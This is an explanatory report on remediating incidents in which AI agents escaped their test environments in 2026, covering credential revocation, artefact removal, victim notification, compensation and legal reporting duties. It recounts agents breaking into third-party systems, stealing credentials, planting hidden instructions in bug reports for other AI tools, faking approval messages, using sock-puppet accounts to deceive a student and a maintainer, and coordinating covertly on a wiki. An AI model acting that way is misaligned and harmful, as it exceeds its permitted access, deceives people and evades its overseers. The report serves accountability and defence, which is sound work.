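Public registries come closer to having two usable lists. RubyGems (2025) reported that its own systems detect 70–80% of the packages it eventually removes. That percentage leaves out harmful packages that nobody found, so it isn't the share of all harmful packages that the systems detect. To estimate that share, the registry would also need to know how many packages were found independently by both its systems and outsiders.

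People other than the victims can also supply the second list. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so it had hardly any users who might complain. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found the posts and published a report on them. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite a search by the research organisation Transluce, which found earlier agent activity on urlquery.net, a service that checks web addresses for malware. Such searches can cover places that neither the evaluator nor the victim was checking, but they find only traces that agents leave in public.

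### Cancelling access and closing accounts

Any repair starts with stolen credentials, because they keep working until their owner cancels them. The evaluator usually can't cancel them, but it can tell the owner which credentials the agent saw and when, without repeating the passwords in an email. The credentials to report include every secret that appears in a tool result, whether or not the agent used it.

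Cancelling a credential doesn't undo what someone did with it. RubyGems told package owners to look for versions they had not published, releases that had unexpectedly disappeared, and owners they didn't recognise. An outsider whose password appears in an agent's transcript needs a similar list of things to check in the system the password opened.

Replacing a credential as a precaution can disrupt the people who rely on it. After the developer tool Axios was compromised, OpenAI replaced the certificate that identifies its Mac applications as genuine. Its investigation had found mitigating factors, but it treated the certificate as compromised anyway. As a result, older versions of four applications stopped receiving updates on 8 May 2026 and may no longer work. Replacing one database password is far less disruptive, so evaluators should expect affected companies to decide differently about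 different credentials.

The owner should first replace any credentials that can create others. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created in Artifactory and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages. But agents had used a signing key to regain administrator access the day before, and as long as that key still worked, anyone who held it could have created another administrator account.

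Accounts that the agent opened need the same treatment, including those it hardly used. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol registered with six providers of domain-name and tunnelling services, so the cleanup meant dealing with six companies. When an agent has published an account's login details, as Mythos 5 did with one of its GitHub accounts, the first step is to lock the account. Deleting it immediately would destroy the record of who used it, and on some services would let a stranger register the same name.

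Changes inside other people's systems are harder to repair from a distance. Anthropic's internal research model put a remote-control script on a stranger's machine, and the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 altered a system's settings to make it easier to enter. New passwords would not undo either change. The evaluator should tell the owner exactly what the agent changed and where, and offer to pay for the repair work. It should not log in the way the agent did to remove the script, because that would mean entering the system without permission a second time and altering evidence.

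Evaluators can't rely on the agent to repair the damage. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 225 replays of the AISI incident with each of ten models. In 42% of the replays, the model continued the attack or prepared to. In the rest, the model typically left its earlier actions against the maintainer in place. Recognising the mistake and stopping is better than carrying on, but someone can still accept a malicious proposal that the agent has already submitted.

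### Packages and copies of stolen data

PyPI's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's package without help from Anthropic. Anthropic later notified the PyPI team and gave it technical details that could help it recognise related activity.

This protected anyone who would have installed the package after that hour, but not the machines that already had it. The owners of those machines need a way to find out whether they have the package. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, keeps records of harmful packages for this purpose. *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), for example, identifies a malicious Ruby package by its name and version. A company can compare such a record with its list of installed software without downloading the package.

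Stolen data may also be in public places that look unrelated to the victim. In the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent took a 16-megabyte private archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. A search for the original file's name or contents probably wouldn't find those parts. OpenAI also found that agents had returned results through public text-sharing sites. The inventory therefore needs to list each place the agent sent data, with any details from the transcript that would help identify the data there.

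### Instructions that other AI tools may still read

AISI's agent left several texts meant for other machines. It wrote a bug report with hidden instructions for AI coding tools, and a fake automated message telling the next agent that the malicious code had been approved and was ready to merge. It also left explanations of how agents in other runs could reuse its accounts.

Nobody can revoke an instruction hidden in a bug report the way they can revoke a password. It may do nothing for months, until a developer asks an AI assistant to summarise old bug reports and the assistant treats the hidden text as an instruction. Whether it takes effect depends on the assistant and its permissions, which the evaluator does not control.

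The evaluator should therefore search its transcripts for every passage the agent published, and look for copies of each one beyond the page where it was posted. People who follow a GitHub project may have received a bug report by email, and others may have made their own copies of the project. The page itself may also have changed. After another user exposed the malware, the agent replaced it with a new variant and publicly claimed to have corrected an honest mistake. Anyone who checked the page later would have seen a different file from the one earlier readers downloaded.

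Investigators who use AI to sort through the artefacts are also at risk, because the artefacts may contain hidden instructions that the model follows. The model should have no tools, credentials or internet access, so that a hidden instruction can at most corrupt its summary.

AISI notified GitHub before publishing its account. Together they removed the artefacts the agent had left and informed the users it had interacted with. GitHub could take down content from accounts that AISI didn't control. AISI has also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour. If the scan turns up older accounts or hidden instructions, those will need to be removed and the affected users informed too.

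### Removing artefacts without destroying evidence

Victims want a harmful file gone immediately, but deleting it too early can hide other victims. Investigators want to know who else downloaded the file, and may need the original to prove what it did. OpenAI preserved the files from the account at Organization 1 before removing them from public view. If it had simply emptied the account, it might have missed the credentials that linked its investigation to Hugging Face's.

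Most of the conflict goes away if the platform hides an artefact before anyone erases it:

1. The platform blocks public access but keeps the content, its earlier versions and its access logs.
2. Owners cancel any credentials the artefact contains.
3. An investigator copies the content, records its hash and notes who could see it and for how long.
4. The platform deletes the content once the investigator has checked the copy and nobody needs the original for legal reasons.

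The evaluator should find the platform's emergency contact in advance, because the first step can't wait for a support queue. If the platform doesn't answer and the artefact is dangerous, such as a working password in a public file, the evaluator should save what evidence it can in a few minutes and then take the file down through its own account. Some evidence will be lost, but that is better than leaving the password public overnight.

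The researchers who studied DSEwiki rebuilt its deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The history helped their investigation, but it also left anything harmful in those pages available to anyone who looked, including an AI agent. After a deletion, someone should check the edit history as well as the page.

### When the clean-up is finished

The cleanup is finished when every entry in the inventory is closed and nothing the agent left behind still works. The requirements for closing an entry depend on the type of entry.

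| Entry | The evaluator can close it when |
|---|---|
| Stolen credential | The owner confirms that it no longer works and has checked how anyone used it |
| Account | Nobody can log in, and its access tokens fail |
| Package | The registry offers no version of it, and the known installers have checked their machines |
| Hidden instruction | A visitor can't find it on the page, in the edit history or in any known copy |
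| Altered or deleted data | The owner has restored it or has confirmed that this is impossible |
| Copied data | The holders have deleted every known copy except sealed evidence |
| Time or distress | The person has had an offer of help or compensation and a chance to respond |

Someone who didn't do the repairs should carry out these checks. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the family of models behind the intrusion. It then found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

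Repair also requires closing the route agents used to get out. On 20 July, OpenAI stopped all runs of ExploitGym and blocked access to Artifactory from its research environment, because agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet. It later removed Artifactory from that environment.

Even then, the evaluator should keep monitoring for a while, including for attempts to log in with cancelled credentials, which would show that somebody still has a copy. A few days would be too short, because agents at OpenAI reused leftover key material about six days after the main intrusion ended. Ninety days would match the storage period suggested earlier for full copies of disks and memory, which investigators would want if they reopened the case.

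Some entries will never close, because no one can prove that a stranger didn't copy a file while it was public, and an affected company may refuse to answer or no longer exist. For these entries, the evaluator should record what remains possible, who could still be harmed and how they can protect themselves, and name a person who will reopen the entry if new evidence arrives.

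## Telling those affected and staying in contact

Only the owner of a system can confirm that a stolen password no longer works or that a deleted record has been restored, so most repairs can't start until the owner finds out about the incident. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July 2026 had noticed nothing. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, points out that the party that caused such an incident also holds most of the evidence, and may not look at it until an unrelated event prompts a search.

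### Whom to tell

One action by an agent can affect several people or organizations, each of whom needs a different message. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents, apparently OpenAI's, that collected exposed access keys and used them to query a crime-statistics service run by the FBI. In the process, they requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which copied their queries and one user's key into a public log. An evaluator would need to tell all three: Vanderbilt, so it can hide the log; the user, so they can replace the key, which would still work after the log was hidden; and the FBI, so it knows which requests came from someone other than the key's owner.

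The same problem arises with online accounts. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents used four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners directly. A service can lock an account, but only the account holder knows where else they used the password. The evaluator should ask the service to forward a message to the account holder and to confirm that it did.

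Software makers also belong on the list of those to notify. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had found in Artifactory to JFrog, the company that makes it, and helped test the fixes. JFrog's other customers were exposed to the same flaws, even though no agent had touched their systems.

### Who sends the message

The evaluator usually has the best records of the run, the developer is better known and has more money for repairs, and a platform such as GitHub already has its users' addresses. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had dealt with. Users are more likely to trust GitHub than an unfamiliar government institute, but they may mistake the message for routine moderation, and any replies go to GitHub's support staff, who know nothing about the test. The message should therefore name the evaluator and give its telephone number.

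Agreeing on a sender in advance also prevents duplicate notices. Models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all went out of bounds in Irregular's tests. If all three developers' models had entered the same company's systems, that company could have received three letters, each describing part of the damage. Irregular ran tests for all three developers, so it was in the best position to send one notice, with each developer confirming its own part. Instead, Anthropic itself notified the three organisations affected in its case. OpenAI reported on 4 August that the third parties affected in its case had also been notified, but didn't say who had notified them.

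Lowenstein Sandler recommends that companies use their contracts with model providers, evaluation firms and sandbox platforms to ask for notice of incidents, including incidents in arrangements they aren't part of. That would help a company that already buys AI services, but it wouldn't have helped the owner of the little-known domain that Irregular overlooked, or a volunteer who maintains code on GitHub.

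### How long it took in 2026

| Who told whom | When the sender knew | When the sender got in touch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI told Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | None |
| Anthropic told three organisations | 24 July | 27 July | Three days |
| Irregular told OpenAI | 27 July at the latest | 29 July | About two days |
| AISI told OpenAI | 28 July | 3 August | Six days |
| AISI told GitHub | 28 July | Before it published on 4 August | A week at most |

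Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and sent its first notices four days later, on Monday 27 July. The weekend may explain the gap. On 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation.

These delays are short because they are measured from when the sender found out. A company that one of Anthropic's models entered in April was told about three months later, and nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic looked at its transcripts.

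The delay in the DSEwiki case is harder to excuse. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on DSEwiki, a German programming site. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the site's moderators were already deleting the agents' pages in June, and that one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the activity for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had applied pressure, but didn't say when it learned of the activity. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September.

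The researchers who studied the wiki found that the posts stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that staff had shut the agents down. If so, the shutdown spared the moderators further work, but they couldn't learn from it what they had been deleting or whether the posts would resume.

### What happened to Sinan Can Demir

Sinan Can Demir is a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas and was 24 at the time. He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships, so in the last week of July he looked for GitHub projects to work on so he would have something to show employers. Reuters (2026) interviewed him and checked his account against archived messages and emails.

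In myNetwork, a program that scans networks, he found a proposed change with hidden code that would install malware. He posted a warning on the project's page. AISI's agent, which controlled the account that proposed the change, replied that the change was harmless. A second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, agreed and pressed the maintainer to accept it.

Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in his own sandbox and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help him assess it. He then stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons". According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he also found the bug report with hidden instructions that the agent had left in another project by the same developer.

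He thought he had caught a human hacker, partly because the hacker was lying to him. AISI then told him that he had been arguing with an AI agent. Reuters doesn't give the date, but AISI's statement of 4 August already mentions the notices to GitHub users, so he probably heard within a week of the alert on 28 July.

AISI also contacted the maintainer. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so Demir has given the only first-hand account from the people the agent tried to deceive. The maintainer had more to deal with than Demir did, because the agent had also sent emails under false names to the maintainer and another developer, some with malicious downloads.

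The maintainer and Demir needed different information. The maintainer needed a list of the false names, messages and files, and a warning to check any AI coding tool that might have read the hidden instructions. Demir had run the code, so the sandbox the agent briefly entered was probably his. Besides learning that his opponent was an AI, he needed to know what the agent could see there, for how long, whether it had read anything, and whether AISI still had a copy of any of it.

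### Telling early or waiting for certainty

Waiting to confirm which companies an agent affected can do more harm than warning some of them by mistake. An early notice may contain errors and send a company searching for damage that never happened. Suppose an evaluator finds 20 companies whose systems its agent may have entered, and the agent actually entered ten. If each company spends three hours checking, an early warning wastes 30 hours at the ten the agent didn't enter. But if the evaluator waits two weeks to be sure, the other ten spend those two weeks with stolen passwords that still work. That is worse than 30 wasted hours, which the evaluator can offer to pay for.

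The contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face on 20 July is a good argument for writing early to those affected. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials without first trying to establish exactly what its agents had done with them. If it had waited to find out, both companies would have taken longer to learn that they were investigating the same intrusion.

Hugging Face had itself published early, on 16 July, when it did not know who the intruder was. It reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity, and gave an address for questions. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, thinks this was the right level of certainty for a first notice. On 27 July Hugging Face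 added a detailed timeline and its findings about customer content. It later corrected what it had said about the length of the intrusion, the datasets and, on 30 July, the role of third parties. None of these corrections would have changed the advice to replace tokens.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Police can waste a good deal of time looking for a criminal when an intrusion came from a test. When OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. By then Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

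A workable rule is for the evaluator to telephone those affected the same day if a stolen credential may still work or somebody is still dealing with a false identity. Otherwise, the evaluator can take up to three days to check the facts, unless the law sets a shorter deadline. The evaluator should send any corrections in a new message to everyone who received the first one, because quietly editing a web page won't reach a company that has already acted on the old version.

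### What to write

The example below is for an invented boat-hire company. An evaluator's agent copied customer records from the company's booking system in May, and the evaluator discovered this on 2 June.

| Part of the notice | Text |
|---|---|
| What happened | We test AI agents by having them attack simulated networks. One of our agents left its simulation and entered your booking database. This was our failure, and we are sorry. |
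| When | 14 May 2026, from 09:12 to 09:55 UTC. Your server log should show requests from our address at those times. |
| What the agent accessed | It copied 212 customer records with names, email addresses and telephone numbers. We have found no card details in the copy. |
| What to do now | Change the database password. Save your server logs and all backups from before 14 May, because they may soon expire. |
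| What we don't know | We have not checked whether the agent changed or deleted anything. We don't know whether anyone else used the same password. |
| Whom to ask | Call Maria Lind, who leads our investigation, through the main number on our website and quote reference 0514-B. We will write again by 9 June, even if we have nothing new. |

The times and the address let the company check the claim against its own records before it trusts the sender. The notice has no links or attachments and does not repeat the password. The sender asks the company to look up the telephone number itself, since a criminal could write a very similar email with a false number.

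The evaluator can rule out card details because it has the whole copy, but it should avoid calling the incident "limited" or "contained" while the company still has logs to read.

A notice to someone like the maintainer has the same six parts, but their contents change. "What the agent accessed" becomes a list of the accounts, emails and files that came from the agent, and "what to do now" starts with not opening them. The notice should also make clear which people were real, because the maintainer may otherwise keep wondering whether other strangers who wrote that week were.

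### How many notices get through

Computer scientists have tested what happens when someone writes to thousands of strangers about a security problem. Most of their messages were about weaknesses that attackers may not have exploited yet.

For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Frank Li and co-authors wrote to the operators of exposed industrial control systems, misconfigured firewalls and servers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. They varied the recipient, the amount of detail and the language. Direct, detailed messages to the network's registered contacts worked best. An additional 11% of these contacts took action compared with a control group that received no message. Messages sent through national response teams were less effective, and a second round of notices to people who hadn't acted brought little improvement.

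In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Ben Stock and co-authors (2016) used more than 44,000 websites with known flaws to test reporting through general email addresses, domain registration contacts, hosting companies and response teams. Each message linked to a report on a web page, so the researchers could see who opened it. Recipients opened 2,064 of the 35,832 reports sent, or 5.8%. When a site's owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%.

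For 100 affected parties, these rates give:

`100 × 0.058 × 0.40 ≈ 2.3`

So about six would open the report, and two would read it and act. In the experiment, roughly a quarter of all the websites were no longer vulnerable after a month, mostly without anyone opening a report. Software updates can fix a known flaw by accident, but they won't replace a stolen password or restore a deleted account, so an evaluator can't count on the harm being fixed if nobody opens the report.

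For *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), Stock and other colleagues sent notifications about more than 24,000 domains and surveyed the recipients. Spam filters stopped some messages, recipients distrusted others, and some owners hesitated to make repairs even after they understood the problem. The researchers also tried social media and the telephone, but found no channel clearly more promising than email.

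Max Maass and co-authors got much better results in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2021). They contacted the owners of German websites that used a visitor-counting tool in a way that could break privacy law. The experiment covered 4,754 sites, and they randomly varied the medium, sender and wording of the messages.

| Group | Share that fixed the problem |
|---|---:|
| No notice | 9.2% |
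| Email from computer scientists about privacy | 33.9% |
| All notified owners | 56.6% |
| Letter from legal researchers about the law | 76.3% |

At the average rate, notifying 100 parties would lead to about 47 repairs that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Sending them the letter would lead to about 67. These results probably differ from Stock's partly because German businesses normally have to publish a postal address on their websites, and because these owners faced a legal risk they could remove by changing a setting. A link to a free tool also let them check whether the change had worked.

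In 2023 the American cybersecurity agency CISA sent 1,754 notices about internet-connected devices with flaws that ransomware gangs were known to use. Owners fixed, protected or disconnected 852 of the devices, or 49%. CISA had no control group, so some of these owners might have acted without a notice.

A known sender and a consequence the recipient cares about seem to matter more than the choice between email and paper. An evaluator has another advantage over these researchers because it can describe something that really happened, at a time the recipient can look up. It also usually has far fewer people to contact. An evaluator that only sends emails has chosen the method that takes the least effort, even though Stock's results suggest that 100 emails may reach only six parties. Telephoning the other 94 at 20 minutes each would take about 31 hours, which four people could finish in a day.

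### When nobody answers

The evaluator should first look for a security.txt file on the affected website. The IETF's 2022 standard gives the file a fixed address so that anyone who finds a security problem can find it. The file must list at least one contact and an expiry date, after which nobody should rely on it. Many small websites don't have one. Site owners have also begun to use the file to address AI agents. In September Willison quoted Hugging Face's file, which jokingly tells agents there is "no need to hack us" and asks them to get their high scores elsewhere.

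If there is no such file, the evaluator can look up the site's network address in a public registry, which usually lists an abuse contact at the company that runs the network. Abuse desks mostly handle complaints about spammers and attackers, so a hurried employee may mistake the report for one of these and suspend the victim's website. The first line should say that the customer is a victim and ask the company to forward the message to the customer without taking the site down.

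The next groups to contact are national computer security response teams. They can often find the right person in a large organisation or a foreign country, and their involvement makes a stranger's warning more credible. Li and colleagues' results suggest also contacting those affected directly, because a team that receives hundreds of reports a day may pass one on without checking whether anyone reads it.

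For an organisation that is hard to find, the evaluator could work to this timetable:

1. On the first day, telephone the company and write to the address in its security.txt file or on its contact page.
2. On the second day, write to the hosting company and the domain registrar, and ask both to forward the notice.
3. On the third day, ask the national response team for help, and send a letter by courier to the registered office.
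4. After a week, have somebody who speaks the local language try again, starting with named managers.

If every attempt to reach the victim fails and a stolen password still works, the host may be able to block outside access to the affected service. This interrupts part of the victim's business without its agreement, so the evaluator should ask for it only when someone else could plausibly find the password.

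### Going back a second time

People who say they have fixed a problem may not have fully fixed it. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li et al., 2016) examined 760,935 website hijackings that Google had detected. Site operators were over 50% more likely to clean up their sites when Google could write to them directly. About 80% of the owners who asked Google to recheck their sites had removed the visible signs of the attack on the first attempt. But over 12% of cleaned sites were compromised again within 30 days, often because the owner hadn't fixed the original vulnerability.

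A second contact after about a month would catch many of these cases. A telephone call with specific questions is better than another copy of the first notice, since repeating a notice achieved little in the vulnerability experiment. The caller can ask whether the owner has cancelled every credential on the list, whether anyone found changes made during the hours the agent was active, and whether someone who didn't do the repair can try the old password.

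The same call is the time to ask about costs that no log contains:

- How many hours did you and your staff spend on this?
- Did you pay for a lawyer, a security consultant or new equipment?
- Did you have to tell customers, and did any of them leave?
- Has it changed whom you trust or what work you accept?
- Is anything about it still bothering you?

The fourth question matters for volunteers. A maintainer who has dealt with invented contributors may start refusing help from real newcomers, and the project then loses the work they would have submitted. The harm to Demir included lost time and a period of doubting his own judgement in public, in front of people whose good opinion he was trying to earn.

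The evaluator should let people choose how much further contact they have, because some will want to hear about every new finding and others will want only one letter. One named person should handle each case throughout, so that nobody has to explain it again to someone new.

### Apology and compensation

In the first public accounts of 2026, only Hugging Face, itself a victim, apologised to its users for any disruption. The statements from OpenAI (21 July), Anthropic (30 July) and AISI (4 August) contain no apology to the people affected, though all three organisations may have apologised in private.

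Lawyers often worry that an apology will be used as an admission. In England and Wales, the Compensation Act 2006 provides that an apology or an offer of redress does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence. Evidence from hospitals also suggests that openness need not increase claims. In the early 2000s the University of Michigan's hospitals began to disclose medical errors, apologise and offer compensation where they were at fault. Allen Kachalia and co-authors (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.75. The study compared the hospitals only with their own earlier records, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole decline.

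The same three accounts mention no payments to affected parties. OpenAI did add Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models' cyber abilities. That access suits a technology company with its own security team, but it would be of little use to the high-school teacher whose chemistry wiki, as Nolan reports, the agents edited close to 30 times.

A company's compensation can start with its invoices and the hours its staff spent on the problem. If two employees of the boat-hire company spend 15 hours each at $40 an hour and a consultant charges $2,500, the total is $3,700. The evaluator should pay this quickly and without requiring the company to give up later claims, because the company may not yet know the full damage. Individuals rarely have invoices, so a fixed sum is simpler, perhaps $500 for someone who lost a day, and more if they can show a larger loss.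 These amounts are small compared with the cost of testing a frontier model.

Demir's case is a little different because he also did useful work. Companies often pay outsiders who report security flaws, and an evaluator could reasonably pay the same rate to someone who stops its agent.

### Whether an explanation helps

Studies of debriefing are mixed on whether learning the truth relieves people or upsets them further. The closest comparison is an experiment at Indiana University, where Tom Jagatic and co-authors (2007) sent students fake emails that appeared to come from their friends, to see how many would enter a password. The students had not agreed to take part. About 1,700 people learned of the experiment when the researchers revealed it, and some were furious. But only 30 (1.7%) complained to the university's support centre, and seven asked the researchers to remove their data. Many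 of the angry students wrongly believed that the researchers had broken into their email accounts.

That misunderstanding is easy to prevent. A notice to someone who received a deceptive email should specify whether the agent also entered their account or computer, even if it did not. Complaints are an imperfect measure of distress, though, because people can be upset without writing to a support centre.

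Simply correcting a deception may also not be enough to undo its effects. In a 1975 experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard, students tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received false scores. The researchers then explained that the scores had nothing to do with the students' answers. Students given high scores still rated their ability higher than those given low ones. A fuller explanation that described how such impressions outlast the evidence for them removed most of the effect.

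Someone whom an agent has persuaded to doubt their own judgement may therefore need to be told more than that it was an AI. AISI could show Demir the reasoning in which the model planned to delay the second account's comment so that the comment would look independent. He could then see how the agreement against him came about, and that nobody had honestly examined the code and found him wrong.

Debriefing of this kind is different from the counselling session of the same name, in which people go back over a frightening event in detail. In a 1997 trial with burn patients by Jonathan Bisson and co-authors, 26% of those who received such a session had post-traumatic stress disorder 13 months later, compared with 9% of those who didn't. The groups were not perfectly matched at the start, which weakens the comparison. Even so, an evaluator should offer a conversation and let the person decide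 how much of the episode to discuss.

### When a notice does harm

Some notices would take more of the recipients' time than they are worth. Anthropic's internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company. If Anthropic wrote to all 9,000 and each recipient spent ten minutes on the message, that would take 1,500 hours, mostly over a few requests that left only a line in a log. It makes more sense to publish the scanning addresses and times, so that anyone who finds such a line can identify it, and to write individually only where the agent got in, tried a password, or contacted a person.

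This exception should be narrow, because an evaluator can easily persuade itself that staying silent is kinder. Embarrassment to the evaluator or alarm to the recipient isn't enough reason to withhold a notice. The evaluator should tell recipients if they could act on the information, for example by replacing a password, ignoring a false contact or claiming costs. If the test deceived them, the evaluator should tell them even when there is nothing left to do, because otherwise they will go on believing something false.

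A notice can also expose the victim. If an email about an unprotected database goes to a shared inbox, everyone who reads that inbox learns that the database is unprotected. A notice may also cause trouble for an employee, such as one who left a password on a public page. The first message should therefore go to the owner or a security contact, describe the system without saying who was at fault, and leave the technical details for a call. If the recipient might be at risk from someone close to them, such as an employer or a partner who reads their mail, the evaluator should first ask for a safe way to talk.

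People can be identified from a public report even if it leaves out their names. In its report, AISI called Demir "PERSON_C" and left out the project's name, but Reuters found him through the public page where the argument had taken place, and he agreed to an interview. The maintainer has given no interview, but SC Media printed the maintainer's account name. Before publishing, an evaluator should show affected people the passages about them, warn them that journalists may identify them, and ask how they want to appear. Anonymity is the right default for most people, but Demir had been trying to impress employers. An evaluator in AISI's position could offer someone like him a signed letter confirming that he had caught its agent.

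## Reporting to authorities

AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered its incident, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI when OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July, as Lowenstein Sandler recounts. But OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the break-in, apparently had no duty to report it to California, its home state. Most reporting laws deal with companies that lose customer data or AI products that injure people, and they can easily fail to cover an agent that goes beyond the limits of its test.

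### What each law requires

Data breach law is the oldest of these regimes. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to report a breach to its data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to them is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them too. Both duties apply even if the intruder meant no harm. UK law has kept the same rules.

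American states define a breach more narrowly. In California a copied name and home address don't count, but a name with a Social Security number does, and so does an email address with its password.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days, but Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, does. Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the code's timetable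 as a first report within two to 15 days, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, but its current effect is doubtful. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) said the article would apply from August 2026. The amending law from the Council of the EU (2026) does not change the article, but it postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in areas such as hiring, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts other deadlines in 2028.

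California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

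A 2022 federal law requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, to report major cyber incidents to CISA once the agency's final rule takes effect. CISA had postponed that rule to May 2026, so operators should check its current status. Banks already have a separate, stricter deadline.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
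| GDPR Article 33 | Controller | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware | In force |
| GDPR Article 34 | Controller | People at high risk | Without undue delay | In force |
| UK GDPR Articles 33 and 34 | Controller | UK data protection regulator; people at high risk | As in the EU | In force |
| California breach law | Business that owns the data | Affected residents; the attorney general if there are more than 500 | 30 days after discovery; attorney general within 15 days of telling residents | In force |
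| New York breach law | Business that owns the data | Affected residents and state agencies | 30 days after discovery | In force |
| AI Act Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | EU AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | In force |
| Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | EU AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
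| AI Act Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
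| Critical-infrastructure law (2022) | Operator | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Starts with CISA's final rule |
| Federal banking rule | Bank | Its federal regulator | 36 hours | In force |

### A bicycle shop's customer records

Suppose an American vendor is testing an American developer's agent. Someone has left an internet connection open, and on Tuesday 6 October 2026 the agent copies 640 customer records from an online bicycle shop in the Netherlands. The records contain names, email addresses and delivery addresses. The vendor finds the transcript at 10:00 on Monday 12 October, Dutch time, and tells the developer at 16:00 the next day. On Wednesday morning the vendor calls the shop, which finds the agent's requests in its log by 15:00.

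| Organisation | When it knows | What it must do | What it may have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Monday 12 October, 10:00 | Nothing | Comply with the GDPR for its copy, if it has a European business |
| Developer | Tuesday 13 October, 16:00 | Nothing for certain | Report to the AI Office by 18 or 28 October, if it signed the Code |
| Shop | Wednesday 14 October, 15:00 | Assess and document the breach; report by Saturday 17 October, 15:00, unless a risk is unlikely | Tell its customers, if the risk to them is high |

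The shop's 72 hours start on Wednesday afternoon because European regulators treat a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has exposed personal data. Because the vendor has the transcript, the shop won't have all the facts by Saturday, but Article 33 lets it report in stages. If the vendor can show that the copy never left its machines, the shop may be able to conclude that a risk is unlikely and skip the report. If the records had included readable passwords, the shop would probably have to write to all 640 customers.

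The vendor knew two days earlier, but that didn't start the 72-hour deadline. The GDPR requires a processor, a company that handles data for a controller, to tell the controller about a breach, but the vendor wasn't handling data for the shop. An American vendor without European business is probably outside the GDPR. A vendor with a European office may count as a controller of the copied records, and a leak from its archive would then be a second breach with its own 72-hour deadline.

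Under the Code, the developer has five days (until 18 October) to report the event if it classifies it as a serious cybersecurity breach, or 15 days (until 28 October) if it classifies it as a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right in the EU. It could also argue that 640 addresses don't amount to a serious incident. California's law wouldn't apply because nobody was hurt and the agent didn't deceive its developer, and New York's wasn't yet in force.

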